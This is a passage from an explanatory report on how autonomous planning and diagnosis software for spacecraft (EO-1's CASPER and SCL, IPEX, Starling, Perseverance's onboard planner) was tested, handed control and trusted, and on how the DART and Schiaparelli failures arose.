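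NASA also worked on Livingstone 2 for the X-34 and X-37 experimental vehicles, but both programmes ended before it could fly on them. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) concluded that model-based diagnosis had not brought spacecraft operations the benefits they had expected. They drew on experience with several testbeds and flight experiments, and Kurien had helped develop the method Livingstone 2 used to track faults over time. Work on the approach has continued on smaller spacecraft. In *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Spacecraft*, Djebko, Puppe and Kayal (2019) applied it to SONATE, a satellite made of three small cubes.

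## How did onboard planning become routine on satellites?

Onboard planning became routine on Earth Observing-1, the NASA satellite that also tested Livingstone 2. JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment planned and took its first image on the satellite in January 2004. Ten months later the mission adopted the experiment's software as its main operations system and used it until 2017. The developers kept the satellite's existing flight software underneath, transferred control in small steps and corrected errors as they appeared in flight.

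### From one image to the next

The experiment combined image analysis, a planner called CASPER and an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language). Operators sent a list of targets, such as the volcano Mount Etna. After the Hyperion camera photographed Etna, an analysis program counted the pixels that looked hot in infrared light and compared the total with an earlier image's. If new lava had appeared, the satellite sent the image to Earth, and the program could request another from CASPER. If nothing had changed, the satellite could discard the image and photograph the next target. Other programs detected clouds, floods and ice, mostly by comparing brightness at a few wavelengths with fixed thresholds.

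A new request could conflict with the existing plan, for example by needing storage that another image would fill. CASPER listed the conflicts, chose one, changed the plan to resolve it and repeated this until no conflicts remained. It continuously repaired a single plan, unlike Remote Agent's planner, which had produced each plan in one batch. Because the satellite's processor was so slow, the developers gave CASPER a model with only a handful of resources, but planning still took tens of minutes.

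SCL worked on a scale of seconds. It expanded each planned activity into commands, checked that the satellite was ready for each command and then checked that it had worked. The flight software treated these commands exactly like commands from the ground.

Some decisions were still made on the ground. Ground software calculated when the satellite would pass over each target, and operators managed the momentum of the reaction wheels that turned the satellite. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the planning system controlled everything except orbital manoeuvres.

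### One hazard, four safeguards

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems studied the commands that the software could issue and listed the ways they might cause damage, such as by turning the satellite towards the Sun while its camera covers were open. For each hazard, the team looked for safeguards in the operators' procedures, the planner's model, the executive and the flight software, and adopted every one that took reasonable effort.

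| Layer | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Operators | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Refuse to start a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun |

CASPER relies on a prediction of where the covers will be, while SCL reads their position just before the turn. If a cover fails to close as planned, the plan may still appear safe based on CASPER's prediction, but SCL can stop the turn.

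On June 19, 2005, the executive's safeguard corrected an error in CASPER's plan. While resolving a conflict between two overlapping images, CASPER kept an activity that opened the covers but not the matching one that closed them. It then deleted later images because they conflicted with the open covers, but kept the commands that turned the satellite back towards Earth after each image. When SCL reached one of these commands, it found the covers open and closed them before starting the turn. Closing the covers also allowed CASPER to schedule images again.

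The layers were not fully independent, however, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two consistent but could also copy an error from the model into the checks. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) includes an example of this risk. According to the text, Hyperion's cover must be open for a certain calibration, but the planner's rule and the generated check both require it to be closed. This may be only a mistake in the paper, but a generated check could not have caught such an error in flight because it would have contained the same one.

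SCL's checks also depended on timely readings. In August 2004, SCL stopped the recorder a couple of seconds before the cameras had stopped sending data. SCL had a rule against this, but the commands were planned so close together that its record of the cameras' state was out of date. For some time-critical commands, readings arrived too irregularly to support every check, so the team left out several. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, SCL then issued these commands much as the original flight software would have run a stored sequence.

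Two further precautions worked regardless of which command the software issued. The software ran on the image recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main computer, and operators could block all its commands at a single connecting program. Remote Agent had a similar cut-off.

### Choosing from 275 billion cases

Earth Observing-1 had already flown for about three years, so the team could compare their models with the satellite's records. They had CASPER plan images that the satellite had already taken, and engineers compared its commands with those that operators had sent. If two commands appeared in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. The team also replayed recorded satellite data to the software to check its predictions of how long each command would take and what it would change.

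For the simulator tests, the team described each case with 22 parameters for the satellite's state and 16 for the mission, such as the start of an eclipse. Even two values per parameter would give 2<sup>38</sup> combinations, about 275 billion. The team started from a normal week of operations and chose five values for each parameter: the normal value, the two ends of the acceptable range and two extremes. Changing one parameter at a time takes 4 × 38 + 1 = 153 cases. Testing every pair of values separately would take 17,575, so the team planned to cover many pairs in each case, as Remote Agent's testers had, and bring the total below 100.

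Nearly all of these cases contain something unusual, so to test ordinary operations the team also drew values at random from normal distributions, with 95% of them inside the acceptable range. For example, an eclipse normally began 60 minutes into an orbit, and anything within five minutes of that was acceptable, so the standard deviation was 2.5 minutes. Other random sets favoured extreme values. In other tests, the simulator changed readings during the run, sometimes at moments unrelated to any command, to imitate faults and other surprises.

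JPL estimated that a two-month test period had room for about 2,400 of these generated cases, at two hours each, but the team may have run fewer. Cichy and colleagues report more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months, or a little over 310 week-long cases. Neither account includes the number of defects the tests found.

The team cared most about safety because it could tolerate a missed image but not damage to the satellite. One simulator checked the software's actions only against CASPER's own model, so the team added a safety monitor designed without knowledge of CASPER's or SCL's model. The monitor checked the actual commands against the constraints from the hazard review. This was a stronger test, although it would still have missed any hazard that the reviewers had overlooked.

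Before a new version could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on workstations without an identified failure, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds. By the 3/*n* rule, a year without an identified failure rules out only failure rates above about three a year, and only under conditions like those in the simulator.

### Handing over control

The team gave the software control of the satellite one function at a time.

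| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | An analysis program detects clouds on board |
| May 2003 | SCL runs on board for the first time |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out plans that CASPER made on the ground |
| October 2003 | CASPER, now on board, commands a camera calibration and a transmission to Earth |
| January 2004 | CASPER plans and takes an image |
| March 2004 | The software chooses a new target after analysing an image |
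| May 2004 | The team completes the validation tests |
| November 2004 | The mission adopts the software as its main operations system |
| January 2005 | The software begins to operate around the clock |

To pass validation, the software had to complete each of four tasks five times: taking an image, sending data to Earth, deciding whether to keep an image, and choosing a new target based on its analysis. Like Remote Agent's objectives, these criteria set no maximum failure rate. Two attempts in April 2004 failed, and the team continued until it had 20 successes.

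When the software classified an image as too cloudy to keep, it ran a dummy step instead of deleting it, and the satellite still sent the image to Earth. Scientists could then check the classification before trusting the software to discard data.

### What went wrong in flight

By July 2005 the team had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which had caused the loss of images. Anomalies were generally more frequent after new software releases. JPL calls modelling errors the most common type, but of the 14 anomalies it describes in detail, six were software errors, five were modelling errors and three were operator errors.

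Gaps in the testbeds explain several of the problems. In July 2004, SCL did not start a transmission because one of its rules first required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at set levels. On the satellite, those readings became valid only after the transmitter was on. The testbed had no transmitter, and its simulator always showed the values for "on", so the faulty rule had passed every test. Operators had to start the transmission themselves. Another rule, which was correct, limited the harm by preventing SCL from erasing the recorder before the images had reached Earth.

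An earlier failure came from the way the software shared its processor with older programs. In November 2003, during CASPER's first attempt to take an image, the new tasks and the heavy recording load blocked a memory-checking task for more than eight seconds. The older software classed that task as critical, so the processor restarted. The team could not reproduce the failure on the testbed and found the cause by reading the code.

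Actions on the ground also caused unexpected behavior. In January 2005, operators switched on the transmitter for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transmitter to change only from off to on or from on to off, so CASPER deleted the next planned contact, which would have switched on a transmitter that was already on. The operators later switched the transmitter off, but CASPER did not restore the contact. In May, a new ground procedure deleted a file of goals while CASPER was reading it, and CASPER stopped running.

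CASPER's method of repairing plans caused the worst failure that JPL describes. In February 2005, CASPER tried to separate two overlapping images and left the satellite in a state that conflicted with every later image. It kept deleting them until operators noticed that none were arriving, and the mission lost 11 images. The team patched the scheduling program, but the incident with the open covers began with the same kind of overlap four months later, so the patch had not fully fixed the problem.

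These 25 anomalies amount to nearly 14 a year. At that rate, a program would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a year in the simulator without a failure. Many of the anomalies were minor, and the simulator might not have counted them as failures, but the difference between flight and simulation still suggests that flight included conditions the tests lacked. If only the four anomalies that lost images count, the rate is about two a year, which a year without failures in the simulator could not rule out.

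### What twelve years of use add

NASA credits the software with more than 67,000 images and about three million commands between 2004 and 2017. It ran around the clock for just over 12 years without losing the satellite, a record that can support a stronger claim about safety than Remote Agent's 35 hours. If losses occur at a constant rate, 12 years without one rules out rates above about one every four years, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, 35 hours rules out only rates above one every 12 hours.

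One loss every four years would still be unacceptable for most missions. The calculation also treats many software versions as one program. It covers the software, its operators and the underlying fault protection together, so it doesn't measure how safe CASPER would have been alone.

Long service also tested the software under actual patterns of use, which ground tests can seldom match. CASPER's worst failure, caused by overlapping images, came more than a year after its first image. A two-day experiment with a prepared scenario would probably have missed it, along with most of the mistakes operators made during routine work. The team also learned whether it could maintain the software without stopping the mission.

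The software also proved useful over years of operation. The mission's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million in fiscal 2005 to $1.6 million in fiscal 2006, and JPL attributes about $1 million of the saving to the software. When hardware problems closed two ground stations that normally handled over half of the satellite's passes, the team could build new schedules within hours.

The claimed gains in science are less certain. JPL reports a hundredfold increase in "science return", but that figure compares the 97,350 megabytes of data collected with the 837 megabytes that the software selected for transmission. The ratio measures savings in radio capacity, and calling it a gain in science assumes that the discarded data had little value. JPL's estimate of $113 million in benefits over five years is weaker still, because $108 million of it comes from assuming that the software made the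 satellite's science ten times as valuable.

A better measure comes from a network of satellites and ground sensors that alerted Earth Observing-1 to possible eruptions. More than 35% of the images taken after these alerts showed volcanic heat, over 100 times the rate for a satellite instrument that monitored continuously. This shows that the alerts led to useful images, though the result reflects the performance of the whole network.

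The record provides less evidence of how onboard planning would handle a serious equipment failure or a long period without contact from Earth, because hardware faults were rare and operators contacted the satellite several times a day. They used one of these contacts to start the stalled transmission in July 2004. A probe with only one contact a week would have had to wait until the next one.

### A smaller satellite, then a group

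JPL reused CASPER on IPEX, a CubeSat 10 centimetres on each side, launched in December 2013. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) describes CASPER's new model, which covered the battery, data storage, cameras, radio and two computers. Magnets kept the satellite stable, so CASPER had no turns to plan. Instead of Earth Observing-1's older flight software, IPEX used programs on Linux, which could restart the main components if they failed.

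The model accounted for the satellite's weaknesses. If the battery ran very low, CASPER stopped using the second computer until the charge recovered. If storage filled up because transmissions were slower than expected, CASPER could delete old data that would probably never reach Earth. The cameras and second computer also produced electrical noise that made it harder for IPEX to receive commands. CASPER could therefore use them only during fixed periods, which limited how long a bad plan could interfere with the radio.

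By April 2014, IPEX had operated autonomously for more than 40 days and processed over 450 images, including more than 93 that it had taken in response to its own analysis. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload Experiment CubeSat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2017) reports that the mission had already met its success criteria by then and continued until January 2015. IPEX supports the case for reusing a reasoning engine with a new model, but it was a much simpler satellite than Earth Observing-1, with fewer ways for a bad plan to cause harm.

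NASA's Starling mission spread planning across several satellites. Benz's *Starling CubeSat Swarm* describes four small satellites launched together in July 2023 into an orbit 575 kilometres high. From August 2023 to May 2024, they studied the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, by measuring GPS signals that had passed through it. Features of the ionosphere may last only a short time, so the satellites shared their findings by radio. According to Tech Briefs, each satellite acted on its own best results and updated its plan when new information arrived.

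When four satellites share the decisions, none of them has to direct the others, but the group can fail in ways that tests of a single satellite cannot reveal. If a message arrives late, two satellites may plan from different information, and the group may miss a target or observe it twice even if each plan is correct by itself.

Tech Briefs lists Starling as the first mission with fully distributed planning on several spacecraft and the first to use a general-purpose automated reasoning system on a spacecraft. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier Remote Agent experiment, unless "general-purpose automated reasoning system" has a narrower meaning here.

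In a separate experiment called ROMEO, the Starling satellites also planned and carried out engine burns on board (Miller, 2024), a task that Earth Observing-1's planner never controlled. Large groups will need this ability to hold their formation without an operator for every satellite. A wrong burn wastes fuel and may put a satellite on a course towards another, so it can be worse than a lost image.

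NASA called Starling's primary mission a landmark achievement and planned to test next how Starling could coordinate its movements with Starlink satellites, according to ExecutiveGov's *NASA’s Starling Mission Demonstrates Autonomous Swarm Operations*. NASA scheduled a second round of scaling tests to begin in 2026, on computers that could later fly, to find out whether the distributed software still works in larger groups.

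## How was the Perseverance rover's planner tested and trusted?

Perseverance has relied on an onboard planner for its daily work on Mars since October 5, 2023. JPL chose a planning method simple enough to analyse, tested it partly on plans the rover had already carried out, and gave it control in stages. By late September 2025, the planner had run the rover for 656 sols (Martian days), and no anomaly had forced operators to return to the old method.

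### Why fixed schedules waste energy

Until then, Perseverance worked like earlier Mars rovers. Operators sent a master list of commands that fixed when each activity began, when the rover slept and when its heaters ran. They wrote this list without knowing how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be. If an activity overran, the rover might have to cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. Operators allowed enough time to keep such cancellations below one plan in 100, according to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022).

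Activities therefore usually ended early. Gaines and colleagues cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities finished more than 20% early on average, and *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, puts the figure at 28%. The rover then waited, awake, for the next start time on its list. Waiting drains the battery because the rover uses more power while awake than its nuclear generator supplies, so it has to nap during the day to recharge. Heating also wasted energy, because operators planned for colder motors than the rover usually had.

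JPL began developing the onboard planner in 2016. Operators now send up to 100 activities, each with a priority, an expected length, a range of permitted start times and any conditions, such as "only after the drive has finished". The planner decides when each activity runs, when the rover sleeps and when the heaters come on. People still write the commands inside each activity. Human drivers and separate navigation software, rather than the planner, choose the rover's route. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes two drives in December 2025 that used routes planned by generative AI.

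### One pass through the list

The planner takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the permitted start times and removes any at which the activity would clash with another, draw too much power or run the battery too low. It then checks whether the necessary heating and time awake would fit, and places the activity if they do. It leaves out any activity that does not fit, and never moves or deletes one that it has already placed in that pass.

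A second program, the plan controller, acts as the executive. About once a second, it compares the schedule with what is happening. If the rover is idle, the controller can start the next activity early. If the motors are still cold or the previous activity is running late, it can delay the start. If the delay gets too long, it cancels the activity and the planner tries to schedule it again.

These small adjustments need no new schedule. The planner makes one only when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, when a new plan arrives, or when a timer runs out.

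Suppose the operators request three activities, in order of priority: photographing a rock for 60 minutes, driving for 90 and filming the sky for 30. The planner schedules the photographs for 10:00, the drive for 11:00 and the film for 12:30, with sleep from 13:00. But the photographs take only 35 minutes, so at 10:35 the controller finds the rover idle and checks whether the drive can start. The operators have permitted any start after 10:30, but the wheel motors will not be warm until 10:45, so the drive starts then. Because the photographs ended so early, the planner also makes a new schedule, which moves the film to 12:15 and sleep to 12:45.

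A fixed schedule might have reserved 75 minutes for the photographs, 110 for the drive and 35 for the film. With the same actual durations, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Fixed schedule | Onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10:00–10:35 | 10:00–10:35 |
| Drive | 11:15–12:45 | 10:45–12:15 |
| Film | 13:05–13:35 | 12:15–12:45 |
| Rover goes to sleep | 13:40 | 12:45 |
| Time awake but idle | 65 minutes | 10 minutes |

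### A method simple enough to analyse

Computer scientists call such a method greedy because it makes one choice at a time and never revisits them, so it can miss a good schedule. Suppose two activities each need the same camera for an hour. The more important one can start at any time between 10:00 and 12:00, but the other can start only at 10:00. If the planner gives the 10:00 slot to the more important activity, it has to leave out the other, although both would fit if the more important one started at 11:00. Remote Agent's planner would have undone its first choice and found the schedule that fits both.

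Perseverance's operators must avoid such conflicts by choosing suitable priorities and start times. They can try out a plan before sending it, because a scheduler on the ground uses the same core algorithm as the one on the rover. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes this arrangement. A companion tool shows why an activity did not fit in the schedule.

The main reason for accepting this weakness was speed. The rover's processor runs at 133 megahertz and divides its time among about 90 tasks. But a method that never backtracks also has a running time that engineers can calculate. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give a formula for the amount of computation. The term that grows fastest with the length of the plan simplifies to:

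(8 + 128(1 + *p*)<sup>3</sup>)*n*<sup>3</sup>

Here *n* is the number of activities and *p* is the number of preheats, the warming periods before activities. If *p* stays the same, doubling the number of activities multiplies this term by eight. The work in a backtracking search can grow much faster than this, which is why Remote Agent's planner sometimes ran out of time.

The team aimed to keep each run of the planner under 30 seconds. Runs on Mars have averaged six seconds, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025). Remote Agent's planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan, though on a slower processor.

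The analysis also led the team to change how the planner schedules preheating. Motors are colder early in the day, so the length of a preheat depends on when it starts, but the time it must start also depends on its length. An early version of the planner solved this with a root-finding algorithm, which makes repeated guesses until one is close enough. The team replaced the algorithm with a table of heating times that the planner can look up in a fixed number of steps. They could then argue that the planner always finishes, because the size of the input limits the work each part of the planner does. A run can still leave out activities, but it always produces a schedule.

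### Features the team left out

While the planner runs, the rover keeps following the old schedule. Any activity placed in the next few moments might be due to start before the new schedule is ready, so the planner places nothing new in that period, called the commit window. If the window is long enough for the planner's slowest run, time is wasted whenever the planner finishes sooner.

The team built a model that predicted how long each planner run would take from features such as the number of activities, so that the planner could adjust the window. They decided the gain did not justify the extra flight software and testing, so the rover uses a fixed window. The plan controller recovers some of the lost time because it can start activities early once the new schedule is ready.

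Other features are in the flight software but remain switched off. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, lists several, including one that would choose between longer and shorter versions of an activity. They were not useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them. Leaving them off is a sensible use of limited testing resources, because every optional feature can interact with all the others.

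The team also limited what the planner could do. It cannot change the periods set aside for communication, and its requests to put the rover to sleep or wake it go through the same checks as an operator's commands. The fault monitors that protect the rover from human mistakes also protect it from the planner's mistakes. The rover's safety therefore did not depend on the planner alone, but testers still had to show that the planner worked safely with these checks and monitors.

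The planner and its controller run as separate concurrent tasks, and an error between concurrent tasks stopped Remote Agent. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) names only one formal method used on Perseverance's planner, static code analysis. Parjan and Gaines mention that the rover's software developers also used model checking, but don't say whether the developers had applied it to these two tasks. Chien gives several reasons why formal methods remain rare in such software. Engineers have to write precise descriptions of the program and of the properties to check, and these descriptions may be wrong. Spacecraft planning also mixes exact times with continuous quantities such as energy, which are hard to represent.

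### Testing one capability at a time

The project aimed to start using the planner 90 days after the February 2021 landing. Instead, the test campaign began that October, and most of the software testing took place in spring 2022. The delay helped the testers because by then they had records from hundreds of sols of work on Mars.

Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign covered 154 requirements with 32 verification activities, each a set of test cases for one capability, such as managing the battery or handling a failed rover activity. A table linked every requirement to the tests that supported it, and many requirements needed evidence from several sets. Reviewers examined the proposed cases before the formal run and the results afterwards. Reich and Chien later counted 35 verification activities, 182 test cases and 139 requirements and design guidelines, but neither account explains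 the difference.

The earlier planners on Earth Observing-1 and IPEX were tested mostly with whole scenarios. Reich and Chien argue that this would not have been enough for a rover, which is more complex than those satellites and works in less predictable surroundings. Perseverance's planner also revises its schedule about 16 times per sol on average. If each revision had only two possible outcomes, a single sol would have 65,536 possible sequences. Testing capabilities separately keeps the number of cases manageable, but it can miss faults that appear only when several capabilities interact.

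The team used four testbeds, each more realistic than the one before:

| Testbed | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Drafting and correcting test cases |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests, at six to eight times real time |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computers | Measuring performance, and testing heating while the rover sleeps |
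| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Full operations, with real driving and instruments |

Scripts set up the tests, ran them and helped analyse the data, so a whole set could run unattended. Engineers still had to look through the results for behaviour they could not explain.

### Replaying real plans

The team also took plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600, converted them into the new format, and simulated them with the planner in control, using recorded temperatures and activity lengths. For a long stretch of driving between sols 385 and 410, engineers compared how far the rover would have travelled under each method.

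These plans gave the testers a record of what scientists actually requested and how the spacecraft performed, which spacecraft teams seldom have. The team considered this record good enough to drop formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a computer runs many cases with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien add that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

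Each recorded sol had only one set of temperatures and delays. Random variation could have shown what the planner would do if the same drive had taken longer or the night had been colder. Operators had also written the plans for those sols around fixed schedules, and their habits were likely to change once the rover could adapt. One such change soon appeared in the integration tests, where operators needed to include more activities in multi-sol plans than the designers had expected. The team therefore had to bring forward a feature planned for the second release.

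### Two sets of tests

That feature is the second of two examples that Parjan and Gaines describe in detail. Because running time rises steeply with the number of activities, the planner considers only part of the operators' list at a time and adds more as the rover works through them. The testers gave it a list of 20 activities and a limit of ten, and it first scheduled the ten with the highest priority. When the rover was about to begin the fifth, the planner added the next five, and it added the last five in the following round.

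Other cases tested which activities should count towards the limit of ten. In one, an activity's time had already passed when the plan began. The first schedule included the eleventh activity, which would have been left out if the expired one had taken one of the ten places. The planner had therefore ignored the expired activity, as the requirements specified.

The other example concerned conditions between activities. Suppose activities A, B, C and D form a chain, and C cannot run because its commands never reached the rover. If D requires C to have finished, D cannot run either. The operators can instead let D run if C has finished or dropped out of the schedule. This keeps the activities in order without letting one failure cancel the rest of the sol's activities. The testers made activities fail, overrun or disappear from the schedule and checked which later ones still ran. They chose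 some combinations because the rover's drivers planned to use them.

One test case referred to an activity, X, that did not exist. Activity B could run if A had succeeded or if X was not in the schedule. When the testers made A fail, B was not allowed to run even though X was absent, because the specification treats every condition about an unknown activity as false. This rule seems logically odd but is cautious, because a mistyped reference can block an activity but cannot let one run by accident.

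The planner follows a fixed order of priority, so an engineer can work out the correct schedule for tests like these by hand. Remote Agent's testers needed a separate program for this. Such small tests are less useful for judging a crowded schedule with several heaters, naps and possible delays.

### Heating was the hardest part

The testers found and resolved 57 anomalies, according to Parjan and Gaines, while Reich and Chien count 59 problem reports. Developers changed the software to fix some of the problems, and the testers then repeated the cases that had failed, while for other problems the team gave operators a rule to avoid them. When a new release of the flight software arrived, the testers reran a large share of the earlier tests.

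Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating. The planner has to schedule heating to warm a motor before use and keep it warm until the activity ends. Two activities that need the same motor can share the heat only if they are close enough together in time. Some parts can warm up while the rover sleeps, in which case control of the heater passes from the main computer to another unit and back. If something interrupts a preheat, the planner cannot determine exactly how far the heat has spread. At some times of day, the heater cannot warm the part enough.

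To test these cases, engineers fed false temperatures into the simulators and changed the planner's heating tables. They used the more realistic testbeds to test heating during sleep because the workstation simulation was not accurate enough for this.

Some hardware was poorly suited to flexible timing, even when the software worked as designed. Waldram gives the example of the small arm that handles rock samples inside the rover. Switching its heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, so operators have to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures, which leaves little room to change its heating. In both cases, a planner that met every written requirement could still have caused trouble, so engineers who knew the hardware had to help plan the rollout.

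### Handing over the rover

In July and November 2022, the team ran the planner on the test rover. The second of these tests included its first drive with the planner in control. Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023:

- For about 30 minutes, the planner ran dummy activities that moved no hardware. It started some early and others late, and stopped one that ran too long.
- The next trial added communication periods, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities.
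- In the last trial, the planner controlled the rover for an entire sol of real engineering and science work.

Operators also had to learn a new way of working. More than 150 staff took a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. In August 2023 the team held a two-week rehearsal with real procedures and the test rover, while also operating Perseverance on Mars. The rehearsal met all its objectives except keeping the heating going during the change from one plan to the next, which it met only partly. For about the first six months of full use, each planning shift had a specialist in the planner's behaviour who could help the others.

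In the first release, in October 2023, the planner could shorten, lengthen and shift activities but mostly kept their order. It saved energy for later sols and could not use it for extra work the same day. This limited what the rover gained but gave operators time to compare the planner's behaviour with their expectations. The second release let the planner reorder activities within the operators' limits and add optional ones if there was enough time and energy. JPL gives May 2024 as the date of the last new capability the mission wanted.

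### Two years on Mars

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols by September 25, 2025. It had gone through 10,688 rounds of making or revising schedules and run 11,864 of the activities that operators requested. A later talk with the same title (Chien, 2026) gives totals of more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

Operators returned to fixed schedules for a software update and for about three weeks in late 2023, when the Sun lay between Earth and Mars, but never because of an anomaly. This is limited evidence that the planner was reliable, because the team had strong reasons to avoid going back. Waldram explains that supporting both methods indefinitely would have required extra procedures and training and increased the risk of mistakes. Even a serious anomaly might therefore not have made the old method the better choice.

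Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Most concerned problems the team caught on the ground. Six involved failed activities, and heating was the most common cause, as it had been among the critical anomalies in testing.

Gaines attributes five anomalies in the first year to flaws in the planner's software. Two of these anomalies caused the rover to lose an activity. In one case, the planner did not schedule an activity, although its software was only part of the cause. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, and the rover rejected the file. For comparison, Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's heavily checked flight software. At that rate, the planner's 45,000 lines would contain four or five. An anomaly is not the same as a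 defect, but the tests seem to have left about as many faults as one would expect from experience.

The planner has also prevented some failures. In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues describe a motor on the rover's arm that took nearly 30 minutes longer than expected to warm up on sol 1250. Under a fixed schedule, the arm would have tried to move too early and stopped with a fault. Various activities had failed this way eight times between sols 142 and 777. The planner waited, and the arm work and a later drive both went ahead. Verma and colleagues estimate that this saved two rounds of planning on Earth.

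In its first year, the planner saved about 10% of the energy from the rover's generator. Roughly half of that was wasted because the battery was often nearly full. Operators still relied on cautious forecasts made on the ground, so they didn't request enough work to use all the saved energy. The planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving by letting drives start earlier and continue later. According to an informal count in Chien's 2025 talk, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully in more than 300 sols after the second release. The effect on the mission as a whole is harder to measure because nobody can know which route and samples the team would have chosen with fixed schedules.

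Operating for 656 sols without a loss is not enough to show that the planner is very unlikely to endanger the rover. By the same calculation as for Earth Observing-1, it rules out only loss rates above about one every seven months. The stronger argument for safety is that the planner has limited authority and runs on top of older protections that operators had relied on since landing.

JPL built the planner, tested it, operates it and published all of these results. Gaines led the development of its flight software and also belonged to the verification team. People who know the code can recognise odd behaviour quickly, but the same organisation also wrote the requirements, chose the test cases and decided which events to attribute to the planner. An outside group could check some of these judgements from existing data. The rover records each schedule with its starting conditions, and JPL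 has a tool that reruns the planner from those conditions and shows every step of its decision.

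## What have failures of uncrewed autonomous spacecraft shown about testing?

Three uncrewed spacecraft failed largely because their tests contained the same wrong assumptions as their software. NASA's DART collided with the satellite it was approaching in 2005, the European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016, and the first Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in 2023.

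None of these spacecraft carried a planner like Remote Agent's. Their software followed a fixed sequence of phases but used its own estimates of position and speed to decide when to begin each phase and how to fire the thrusters. They also lacked the fallbacks that protected earlier missions. Remote Agent's team could stop it with a single command, and Earth Observing-1 could enter safe mode. A lander has no safe mode in the last minutes of its descent, and DART's designers gave it no way to receive commands because they felt this suited a demonstration of autonomy.

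### DART: the velocity reading that seemed unused

DART launched on April 15, 2005, for a 24-hour mission to find and manoeuvre around MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite. NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export rules, but its *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains the main events.

DART's navigation software continually compared its estimate of position and speed with GPS measurements. A setting called the gain controlled how strongly the measurements corrected the estimate. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings.

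That receiver's velocity measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Over three minutes, an uncorrected error of that size shifts the estimated position by 108 metres. The gain was too low to correct it, so the estimate drifted and the software reset itself about once every three minutes throughout the mission. The thrusters kept responding to the false estimates and used far more propellant than planned, which ground controllers noticed but could do nothing about.

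For the final approach, DART had a sensor that bounced laser light off the MUBLCOM satellite. The sensor was set to supply only the direction to MUBLCOM until DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite, and then to supply the distance as well. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. From then on it could steer accurately towards MUBLCOM but could not measure its distance from the satellite.

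The collision-avoidance software activated 1 minute 23 seconds before impact, but it relied on the same navigation data. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that the spacecraft was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

The simulations before launch could not reveal the velocity error because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. The error was a known bug, but the team had never installed the correction. A poorly documented change had made the reset procedure use the receiver's velocity measurement, but most of the team still thought nothing used that measurement. The people who tested and modelled the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the error or reproduce it in the simulator.

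The requirements allowed velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second in either direction, so the receiver was well within its limit. The navigation software was at fault because it could not tolerate errors that the requirements permitted. Simulations with errors across the permitted range would probably have exposed the fault.

The low gain came from a late change. After most of the tests with real hardware, engineers found that one of the simulator's models lacked a unit conversion. They corrected it and then lowered the gain to improve DART's simulated performance near the satellite. Launch was so close that they never tested the new setting properly. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets. Remote Agent's change control board had refused late repairs to avoid this kind of risk.

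### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli's parachute opened 12 kilometres above Mars at 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports an independent inquiry's findings on the next two minutes.

The sensor set a flag when it reached its maximum reading. While the flag was set, the software estimated the lander's orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at that maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

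The mistake became dangerous when the software began to use the radar. The radar measured the distance *d* to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to an altitude *h* using the estimated tilt *θ*:

*h* = *d* cos *θ*

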